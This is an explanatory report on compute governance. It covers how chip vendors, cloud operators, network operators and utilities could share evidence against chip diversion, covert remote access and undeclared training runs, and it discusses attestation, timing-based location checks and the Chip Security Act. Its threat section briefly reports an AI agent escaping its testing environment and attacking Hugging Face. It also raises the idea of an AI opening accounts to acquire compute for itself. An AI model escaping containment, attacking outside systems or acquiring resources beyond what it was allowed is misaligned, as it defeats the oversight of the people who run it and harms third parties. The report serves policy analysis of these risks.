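# Sharing telemetry and threat reports among chip vendors, cloud operators, network operators and power utilities for compute governance

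## What compute governance asks of infrastructure companies

Compute governance attempts to oversee advanced AI through the hardware it runs on. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips for AI work such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) in large data centres. The companies that sell these chips, rent them out, connect them to networks and supply them with electricity each hold part of the evidence about who is using the chips and where, and each can act on misuse in a way the others cannot.

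Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control hardware more easily than the data and algorithms that AI models also need. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Training or running a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current ability, often takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power, so the activity is hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and inspectors can count chips and calculate how much computation they could supply. A few firms also dominate several steps in chip production, including design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

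Sastry and colleagues see three uses for this influence over compute, which are finding out who is building what, steering resources towards some projects rather than others, and enforcing rules. Infrastructure companies matter most for the first and third uses, and a regulator would mainly want telemetry and controls from them. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that equipment or a service produces about its own state and use, such as location, load, power or traffic. A control is an action a company can take on compute or on access to it, such as refusing a sale, suspending an account, blocking traffic or cutting power.

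Sastry and colleagues list several limits of compute governance. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips, so any compute threshold becomes outdated. Some narrow models are dangerous but need little compute. Controls give people a reason to smuggle chips, and monitoring can expose private data and trade secrets or concentrate too much power. The first guardrail they propose is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, so an infrastructure company would only have to apply these measures to a small number of very large customers.

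### One cluster, from chip sale to power supply

Suppose that a developer wants to train a model on a cluster of ten thousand accelerators. A vendor such as Nvidia designs the chips in the United States, TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and equipment makers build them into servers, which may then pass through several resellers. Jacobs attributes much of the difficulty of enforcement to this resale route in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The vendor knows how many chips it sold and to whom, the server maker knows the next buyer, and the reseller knows the one after that. Once a server is running, the vendor may receive information about it through support requests, software updates or an opt-in monitoring service such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

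The servers then go into a data centre, often one that belongs to a cloud operator, a company that rents out computing capacity. (A cloud operator that mainly rents out accelerators is called a neocloud.) The cloud operator knows who pays, which machines the customer uses and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) want such firms to serve as securers, record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers. They compare them to airlines, which must already keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. They claim that billing records and basic data on hardware use are probably enough to distinguish a large training run from other work and to estimate how much compute it used. These records do not show what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The operator would need the customer's code and data to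 find that out.

Some AI developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partnership with the company that does, so the record keeper and the customer are the same firm or close allies. Heim and colleagues would treat internal use like any other customer's. This would formally cover these cases, but the regulator would still rely on a company's account of itself. Evidence from outside the data centre is therefore most useful here.

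The network operator holds some of that evidence. The cluster needs connections to bring in data, let staff and users reach the machines, and perhaps link them with another site. The operator can see how much traffic flows over those connections, when, and between which network addresses, though encryption normally hides the content. Some of the traffic may cross an internet exchange, a facility where separate networks exchange traffic directly. The exchange's operator sees the volume passing between member networks but knows very little about the people at either end.

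Finally, the power utility knows the site's street address, contracted capacity and electricity use. A cluster of this size may make the site a large load, an electricity customer big enough to need separate treatment by the grid operator. The utility cannot tell from its meter who is renting the machines, but it tends to learn of the project early because a developer needs a supply of electricity before the chips can run.

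Four companies can each know a cluster well without realizing that it is the same cluster. The vendor has serial numbers, the cloud operator has an account, the network operator has a block of addresses and the utility has a meter. Nothing in their ordinary business links one to another.

### Five threats

Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place or user not authorised to have them. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro of sending Nvidia-based servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that posed as the real buyer. The scheme brought in about $2.5 billion in sales from 2024 on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* values the servers that the men allegedly diverted at over $510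 million. Super Micro is not a defendant. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (10 October 2026) reports that one of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges.

The way the men allegedly fooled inspectors casts doubt on the claim that chips are easy to count. They filled a warehouse with thousands of empty server shells, and camera images show workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real machines to the dummies. An inspector who counted stickers would have found nothing wrong. Other companies had a chance of noticing. Nvidia says that diverted servers get no official support or software updates, so thousands of machines with no record of either ought to look odd to the vendor. The local utility could have confirmed that the shells drew no power. Neither sign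 would have proved the deception at once, because the cover story was that the servers were awaiting deployment, and real servers in storage also use no power, support or updates. That story would become less believable the longer the servers sat idle, and sooner if someone compared the vendor's records with the utility's.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions similar to this case, with the same kinds of features: buyers that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

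Remote access is the use of accelerators over a network by someone who does not possess them. Most of it is ordinary cloud business, but it becomes a threat when a user legally barred from renting does so through a front company. No chip crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect and the vendor's sales records look normal. The cloud operator may notice that a small trading firm is using as much compute as an AI laboratory. It also sees the address the customer connects from, but if that address is only a relay, it is the network operators further along the route who can see where the traffic goes next.

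An undeclared training run is a threat only where a rule requires developers to declare large runs. US Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues used as their case study, would have required cloud operators to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Where such a duty exists, a developer can evade it by splitting the work among several cloud operators so that each handles only a run below the threshold. How well a single run can be split this way is a technical question, but the remedy is for someone to add up the compute the developer uses across all the operators.

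The next threat is theft, either of a model or of computing power. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Hijackers instead run their own work on someone else's machines, usually through another person's account. In both cases the first sign is likely to be a change in use. Cyber agencies from five countries advised organisations in October 2026 to watch their consumption of tokens, the small units of text that AI services use to measure and charge for use. A sudden spike may mean that an attacker is running up the bill or taking data out, according to Executive Gov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* (2026). The advice shows that ordinary billing data can help detect an attack, but it is meant for buyers of AI services and would not catch a thief who copies weights straight from a server.

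The newest threat comes from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that OpenAI and other developers then disclosed further incidents, often weeks or months late and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Those delays are the best argument for collecting evidence from companies other than the developer. An attack of this kind has to run on someone's machines and leave the data centre over someone's network, so the companies that operate them may have evidence of it.

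The pairings below follow from what each company handles in its normal business, not from a record of solved cases.

| Threat | Who sees the first sign | Who holds the missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Chip vendor: machines that never ask for updates or support | Cloud operator or power utility at the declared site: whether the machines are running there |
| Forbidden remote access through a front company | Cloud operator: use out of proportion to the customer's stated business | Network operator: where the traffic goes beyond the customer's relay |
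| Undeclared large training run | Cloud operator, or the power utility if the developer owns the data centre | Other cloud operators: their share of the same run. Chip vendor: the number of accelerators sold to the developer |
| Theft of model weights or hijacking of compute | Cloud operator: a sudden change in use or in outgoing data | Network operator: where the data went, or where the intruder's commands came from |
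| AI agents acting on outside systems without permission | Network operator, or the victim: unexplained probing and attack traffic | Cloud operator: which customer's work was running on the machines that sent it |

The cloud operator appears in every row. The utility appears in two, and in both its role is to show whether a site is computing on a large scale. This evidence is crude, but it would be hard for a smuggler or a secretive developer to fake.

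### Pieces with other purposes

The four industries already have pieces of a sharing arrangement, which they built for other purposes, mainly cybersecurity, export control and grid reliability.

The most common model is the information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a membership body that collects, analyzes and passes on threat reports, usually for one industry. The idea comes from Presidential Decision Directive 63, which the Clinton Administration (1998) explained in a white paper that May. According to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, the directive told officials to encourage a private-sector center that would pass information to industry and to a threat center at the FBI. NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, lists "sanitizing" among an ISAC's tasks, which in practice means removing details that would expose the company behind a report. Nineteen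 technology firms formed the fourth such center in January 2001, and Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) noted that Congress was already working on a bill to make companies less nervous about sharing proprietary information.

The newest example of such sharing among network operators is the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC, which eight US telecommunications companies, including AT&T, Lumen and Verizon, announced in May 2026. They formed it because, according to a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Eight Telecom Leaders Launch Cyber Information-Sharing Alliance*, "no single company has full visibility into every threat". No single company has full visibility into a cluster of accelerators either, but the ISAC deals with attacks on communications networks and has no mandate to ask what a customer's data centre is doing.

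Government bodies cover more industries. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched on 14 July 2026, receives reports of software flaws, checks them and coordinates the response. It brings AI developers and infrastructure operators together with the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CISA has also set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils in which companies from different infrastructure sectors meet officials. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as advisory, with an initial term of two years. The administration proposed an ISAC for AI security in July 2025, but it was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center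 is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

As of late November 2026, a private non-profit called the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure has members from all four industries, though not for the purpose of overseeing compute. It began in February 2026 with nine companies from communications, energy and finance, none of them a chip vendor or cloud operator. On 29 September, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced nearly fifty members, including the chip vendor Nvidia; the cloud operators Amazon, Google and Microsoft; the network operators AT&T, Lumen and Verizon; and the utilities Duke Energy, NextEra and Southern Company. On 24 November, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) added six more sectors and said it keeps a two-way channel open with the ISACs.

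On membership alone, the alliance comes close to what compute governance would need, though its September list of communications and technology members includes no internet exchange or neocloud. Its purpose is a poorer fit. It aims to defend infrastructure against physical and cyber attack, make open-source code safer, help companies adopt AI securely and speed recovery after a disaster. Its strategy also includes sharing more information with the government about the activities of hostile actors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A report of diverted chips or a front company might conceivably fit there. But the alliance treats AI as a source of attacks on its members and as a tool they want to use safely, and nothing in its published aims would lead a utility to ask Nvidia whether the chips at a new site are supposed to be there.

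## Obtaining evidence from chip vendors

Nvidia could help a utility with that question, because a chip vendor has several ways to learn where its accelerators are. It can check its sales records, send people to inspect the machines, or have the chips identify themselves over a network. Sales records are easy to check, but a dishonest buyer can make them unreliable. Inspections and signals from the chips can still locate accelerators in that case, though both usually need the cooperation of whoever has the machines.

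### Sales and shipment records

A complete history of one accelerator would combine the vendor's serial number for the chip, the server maker's record of which machine it went into, the invoice and shipping papers for each resale, and, if the sale needed a licence, the user and address that the exporter declared. The vendor has only the serial number and whatever its customers choose to pass on.

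Vendors' records are most useful after someone has found a machine in the wrong place. In 2026 Bloomberg reported that servers with Blackwell chips, one of Nvidia's most advanced generations, were in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, then confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but an investigator could start with its records, which presumably do. Malaysia's trade minister has also urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent re-export.

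Vendor records are much less useful for detecting smuggling in the first place. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that smugglers usually import the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, and that any shell company they used disappears once the chips have gone on to China. Consignments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Every document up to the import can be genuine, so the vendor's files look the same as they would after an honest sale.

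Outsiders see even less of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes in transactions between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. US authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted hardware have reached Chinese buyers. If they are right, the shipments C4ADS traced are worth less than one per cent of that total.

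### Physical inspection

Nvidia also checks some machines on site after delivery and says it will continue to, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can conduct its own audits, though Transformer describes its resources as extremely constrained.

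Inspectors who give notice and trust labels are easy to fool, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case. In the essay *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes a US bill that would accept "periodic" audits as proof that nobody has diverted the chips, because an owner who knows the date can move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspection. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but this argument does not require it.

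Labels are the easier problem to fix. An inspector can bring the vendor's list of serial numbers, have the owner switch a machine on, and test the chip's identity using the method described in the next part. An empty shell with a label taken from a real chip cannot pass this test.

The inspector does not have to test every machine. If a site should hold 1,250 servers and a tenth of them are dummies, the chance that a random sample of 30 contains only genuine servers is about 0.9³⁰, or 4 per cent, so the inspection will expose the fraud about 96 times in 100. If only one server in a hundred is a dummy, a sample of 30 will include one only about a quarter of the time. These odds hold only if the inspector, not the owner, chooses the machines, and even a perfect inspection covers only the day on which it takes place.

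### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip, checkable by others, of its identity and of the software it is running. It generally works like this:

1. The vendor builds a private key into each chip. The key is a secret number that should never leave the hardware, and the vendor issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip.
2. A verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before. This stops a cheat from replaying an old answer.
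3. The chip takes measurements of its firmware and settings, in effect short digital fingerprints, and signs them together with the challenge.
4. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature, then compares the measurements with reference values for genuine, unmodified firmware.

Nvidia checks the signed measurements from its own chips. It produces a file of reference values with each firmware build, and its Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with that file and returns a pass or a fail.

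A pass shows that a genuine chip with a known identity and unaltered firmware has just replied, but not where the chip is, who owns it, who is renting it or what it is computing. The result also depends on Nvidia for both the certificates and the comparison. A regulator or clearinghouse that wanted more independence could ask for the signed measurements and check them with its own software, since anyone with the certificates and reference values can repeat the test.

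### Location from the speed of a reply

A signed reply can come from anywhere in the world, so location verification by delay uses the time the reply takes to arrive. A trusted server at a known address, which researchers call a landmark, sends the challenge and measures the time until it receives the signed reply. Only the landmark's clock is used, so a false time reported by the chip would not affect the measurement.

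The measured time covers the journey out, the chip's work and the journey back. If the chip did its work in no time and the cable ran perfectly straight, the whole interval would be travel, and the distance would be as large as it could possibly be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies over fibre within 20 milliseconds (ms) is at most 2,000 km away (200,000 × 0.020 ÷ 2). Each further millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore over fibre. If the reply arrives in 5 ms, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore and cannot be in China. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, because radio links can be faster than ordinary fibre.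 At that speed, a 20 ms reply only shows that the chip is within 3,000 km.

Real cables bend, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so the chip is normally much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the response time. An operator in Shanghai who holds back the reply only makes the chip look further away, because looking nearer would require a reply sooner than physics allows. Delay can therefore cause a false alarm about an honest machine, but it cannot make a machine that is too far away pass the check.

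A relay fails for the same reason. A smuggler could set up a computer in Malaysia that forwards the challenge to Shanghai and sends the answer back. A check based on internet addresses would miss this because the traffic would seem to come from Malaysia, but a timing check would still detect the delay from the signal's trip to Shanghai and back.

Someone who extracts a chip's private key can defeat the test, because an ordinary computer next to the landmark can use the key to sign the challenge at once while the chip works in another country. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, though a flaw could make the extraction easy to repeat. Theft of the vendor's certificate-signing key would be much worse, because the thief could then issue valid certificates for any number of chips that don't exist.

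The easiest way to evade the test is to keep a chip offline, because the landmark can't measure a chip that never responds. Legitimately held chips also fail to respond when they are broken, in storage or in a cluster that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A rule therefore needs to set a limit on how long a chip can go without responding before someone has to explain why or visit the site. Without such a limit, the cover story in the Super Micro case, that the servers were awaiting deployment, would work against this test too.

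The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory tracking, calls delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. That is fair, but export control often requires only ruling out one country. Precision matters near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark in the city would need a reply in about 1.5 ms to rule out a chip in China, which leaves little time for indirect network routes or for signing the reply. The Center's stronger objection is that location doesn't show who controls a server. A server in Singapore could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company, and distinguishing the two requires the cloud operator's customer records.

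According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The cost could be lower, because the demonstration used servers that Google already rents out. Internet exchanges could also host landmarks. These estimates come from people who favour the idea, and they leave out the cost of following up on chips that do not respond, which could easily exceed the cost of the servers.

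### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the nearest thing to such a system in operation, but it began as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to detect overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The software could also show where processors physically were (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), but only if the owner chose to run it. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026.

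The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams measurements from the GPUs, the host computer and the links between them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The data include power use, temperature, utilisation, memory bandwidth, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. The agent cannot change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

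The service supports three generations of data-centre GPU: Hopper (the H100 and its relatives), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It offers attestation, daily or on demand, only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. C4ADS investigators found A100, H100 and AD102-series chips on the regional trade routes. The service does not support the A100 or the AD102 series, which belong to older generations, and it monitors the H100 without attestation. The demonstration on H100s suggests that the chip can support attestation and that the limitation is in Nvidia's service.

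Customers see their own machines on a dashboard, grouped by site. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's technical account in May did not explain how the tool determines a server's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it uses server telemetry and communication delay, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* calls the resulting location approximate. An auditor would want to know how the tool combines the two, because a timed reply to a trusted landmark tests where a server is, while a site name typed in at enrolment is only the customer's declaration.

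Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory in stages. During 2026 it reportedly began to require enrolment from computing providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider compliance programme that requires all neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. They will have to supply information about the location of their products for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

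This is a supplier's condition, not a legal duty, and much about it is still vague. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location in an audit. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed a penalty for refusing. Nvidia's main leverage is future supply. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if that helped customers in Malaysia get approval for GPUs. A buyer who plans to take one large shipment and disappear has no such reason to comply.

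Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It has not said how many it has sold, how many are outside the United States or how many belong to neoclouds, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the software covers. A hundred thousand chips would fill ten clusters of the size described at the start, and Nvidia says it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service alone. So far, the monitored GPUs belong largely to customers who were willing to install the software, and these customers are the least likely to be hiding anything.

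The system does not cover chips from other vendors. AMD also sells data-centre GPUs, and according to ZDNet Korea (2026), the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover both AMD and Nvidia. A law could therefore cover accelerators that Nvidia's contracts cannot. Google has traditionally kept its accelerators, called TPUs, in its own data centres and rented out time on them. It knows where those chips are without any test, so the useful evidence from Google is mostly about its customers.

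### The Megaspeed count

Megaspeed International, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows that a vendor's assurance proves little when outsiders cannot check it. C4ADS linked the company to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it for more than a year over suspected chip diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his dealings with the firm "completely normal" and, according to Tom's Hardware, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

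Huang had also said in 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. Transformer contrasted that claim with open sales of H100s in Shenzhen and a Singapore fraud case that reportedly involved smuggled chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren has since accused him of lying about what he knew. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, he also has a personal conflict of interest because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. None of this shows that Nvidia's count was wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else repeat it.

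The servers that Bloomberg found in Shanghai do not settle the matter. Reports linked the data centre to Alice Huang, but Gigabyte's Malaysian customer remains unnamed, so the machines may never have belonged to Megaspeed. Even if they did, Nvidia could have counted correctly before they left. Some movement is plausible, because in April 2026 Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough power for tens of thousands of accelerators, and any that were there had to be moved or pass to a new owner.

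Several companies could together establish the disputed facts. Nvidia and the server makers could list the serial numbers of everything they supplied to Megaspeed. Nvidia could also give the date of its count and say whether its staff read labels, relied on telemetry or had the chips sign a challenge. The landlord could supply delivery logs and power readings up to April, and Megaspeed could show where each machine went next. Gigabyte could compare the serial numbers of the Shanghai servers with its invoices. If every chip on the list gave a current attestation, and replied too quickly to be in China, that would be strong evidence for Megaspeed. If a listed serial number were found in Shanghai, that would show that the machine had left Megaspeed's possession, but not who had sent it there.

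### The Chip Security Act

No US law yet requires vendors to collect this kind of evidence. The Chip Security Act would, but Congress has weakened it considerably since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification for every covered chip before export, starting within 180 days of enactment. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version 42–0. In June its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

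| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee bill, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exporters must use | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that reliably detects diversion; audits or timed replies can count | Much the same, limited to what the Commerce Department has recommended |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
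| Reporting to Commerce | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce must settle reporting rules within a year | The final rule "may" include a duty to report chips that a check fails to confirm |
| Remote disabling | Commerce must study ways to modify the working of stolen chips | No requirement | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch |
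| Waiver | None | Yes, to protect US competitiveness | Yes, after notice to Congress |

The Senate bill would require a company to report once it obtained credible information, so a company that never looked would rarely have anything to report. Huizenga's amendment would instead require a report after a failed check, once the company has had a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that doesn't respond could then lead to a report, which closes the easiest way to evade a delay test. Unfortunately, the amendment also lets Commerce omit the reporting duty altogether.

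Huizenga's text would also accept periodic written assurances from a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, if the company can show that it keeps secure control of them. (The amendment calls these attestations, but they are statements by a company, with no signature from a chip.) This is probably good enough for a large American cloud operator. But if a company has something to hide, its assurance would be a poor substitute for a test, and Commerce would have to judge which companies to trust.

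The amendment would let Commerce keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security or distribution. That would cover server makers and resellers, and perhaps the company that guards the building where the chips are housed. The amendment would also require Commerce to seek public comment on how companies should securely share information with one another.

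The Act was still not law in early December 2026. The Senate's version of the defence bill already included it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The version the House passed contained nothing comparable, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so Huizenga's amendment was evidently left out. People familiar with the talks told Eastland of Bloomberg that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act in the final bill. Negotiators had not yet released the text, and Congress still had to pass the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

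According to Eastland, the Act will direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. This is closer to the House versions than to Cotton's, because an inventory count could satisfy it. Until the text is published, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it will require companies to report missing chips or leave that decision to Commerce.

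### Objections to chip tracking

The chip industry's main complaint is about feasibility. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Act because it would impose "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). Researchers reply that the H100 demonstration worked. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, adds that Nvidia's own documents show its processors already contain the necessary key. Transformer discloses that the institute also funds Transformer's publisher. IAPS thinks the rollout could take as little as six months.

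The demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often it would raise false alarms across hundreds of data centres, so the industry is right to call it untested in that respect. Calling it "infeasible" is harder to defend now, because the House versions do not require an on-chip mechanism and Nvidia has told every foreign neocloud to run software that it presents as a way to verify location.

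Security experts worry more that attackers could exploit a mandatory mechanism. In arguing against the 2025 bill, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy said that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in military or other critical systems, or even disable them. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for law enforcement. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access mechanism the following year. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia argued similarly, saying its chips should have neither kill switches nor back doors.

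These arguments are strong against remote disabling but weaker against a signed and timed reply, which requires neither access to the customer's data nor the ability to stop the chip. Huizenga's amendment addresses part of the criticism, because it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, changes to hardware or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine cybersecurity. It would also exempt chips in the United States. But the records would still pose a risk, because a government register of the location and user of every exported accelerator would be valuable to a spy or saboteur, even if the test used to collect that information were harmless.

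Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in response to the tracking proposals, and Nvidia fears that foreign customers in general will lose trust in its products. Some critics expect buyers to turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, though Transformer notes that Chinese chips are still well behind in quality and scale. The sponsors of the 2025 bill hope that buyers will stay with US chips. The bill states that security mechanisms could let the United States relax some export controls and approve larger shipments to more partners. For a customer in Malaysia who needs a US licence, faster approval may well be worth a location check. A Chinese regulator has less to gain from such a check, and an open-source agent is unlikely to reassure it when the firmware underneath still comes from Nvidia.

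## Obtaining evidence from cloud operators

A chip in Singapore can pass every location test while a customer in Shanghai uses it remotely. The cloud operator is most likely to notice, because it signs the contract, bills the customer and runs the machines. It can question the customer before the rental begins and later compare the answers with its records of what the machines did.

### The four roles

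Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 how well cloud operators could fill the four proposed roles with their existing tools. In the table, pre-training means the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and inference means running a finished model.

| Role | What the operator does | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards the building, updates firmware, separates customers from one another, runs firewalls | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
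| Record keeper | Keeps data on who used how much compute, and when | Highly feasible; operators already keep many such records |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity, the type of work and the amount of compute | Likely feasible for identity and for large pre-training and inference jobs; not possible for details of the code or training data unless the operator can see them |
| Enforcer | Refuses, slows or ends access | Highly feasible for a whole account; not possible for one particular model unless the operator can see the customer's code or data |

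A cloud operator can go beyond keeping records and act as a verifier, comparing its data with what a customer has claimed. For example, a developer might say that it is training several small models while renting enough compute for one very large one. The operator could check whether the pattern of use matches this claim and ask for an explanation if it does not. Heim and colleagues think spot checks may be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They suggest that regulators could see high-level figures on request, while the operator keeps the details confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them.

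They also separate enforcement from verification. An operator might have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that isn't in its own records, or it might report a breach without closing the account.

Cloud operators have a conflict of interest when they verify their customers' compliance. An operator that finds a violation may lose the customer, and a neocloud can depend on one or two customers for most of its income. Banks have the same conflict, which is why their regulators fine them for ignoring violations. A cloud operator that faces no such penalty has little reason to scrutinize its most valuable customer.

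### Checking a customer

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, first developed in banking, require a provider to identify its customers and their ultimate owners. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that US cloud operators adopt them. The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Above the threshold, operators would gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the United States would press other countries to adopt something similar. Commerce could also bar companies on its Entity List, which covers foreign organisations under special export restrictions, from renting computation above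 the threshold.

Egan and Heim argue that governments can control rentals more precisely than sales. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter cannot take it back or see how it is being used, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster. With rented compute, the operator knows how much each customer uses and can stop the service at any time. This helps only if the operator knows who the customer is, because the power to end a rental is of no use against a front company until someone discovers who is behind it.

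Suppose a trading company in Singapore wants to rent 8,000 accelerators for 90 days. To verify the company's identity, the operator would first confirm that it is registered, that the person signing has the authority to sign, and that the money comes from the company's own account. A three-month-old firm with two employees deserves further questions. Egan and Heim add that the check should establish that a real legal entity is behind the account, so that an AI system could not simply open one to acquire compute for itself. That worry was hypothetical in 2023, but it is less so since an OpenAI agent escaped in 2026.

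The operator would then trace the customer's ultimate owner, following each shareholder upwards until it reaches a person or a parent company with no owner above it. It has to do this because US export rules treat a trading company as Chinese if its owner is a Hong Kong holding company that belongs to a group based in Shenzhen, even if the trading company's office and all its staff are in Singapore. Tracing is slow where company registers accept nominees, who hold shares in their own name for someone else.

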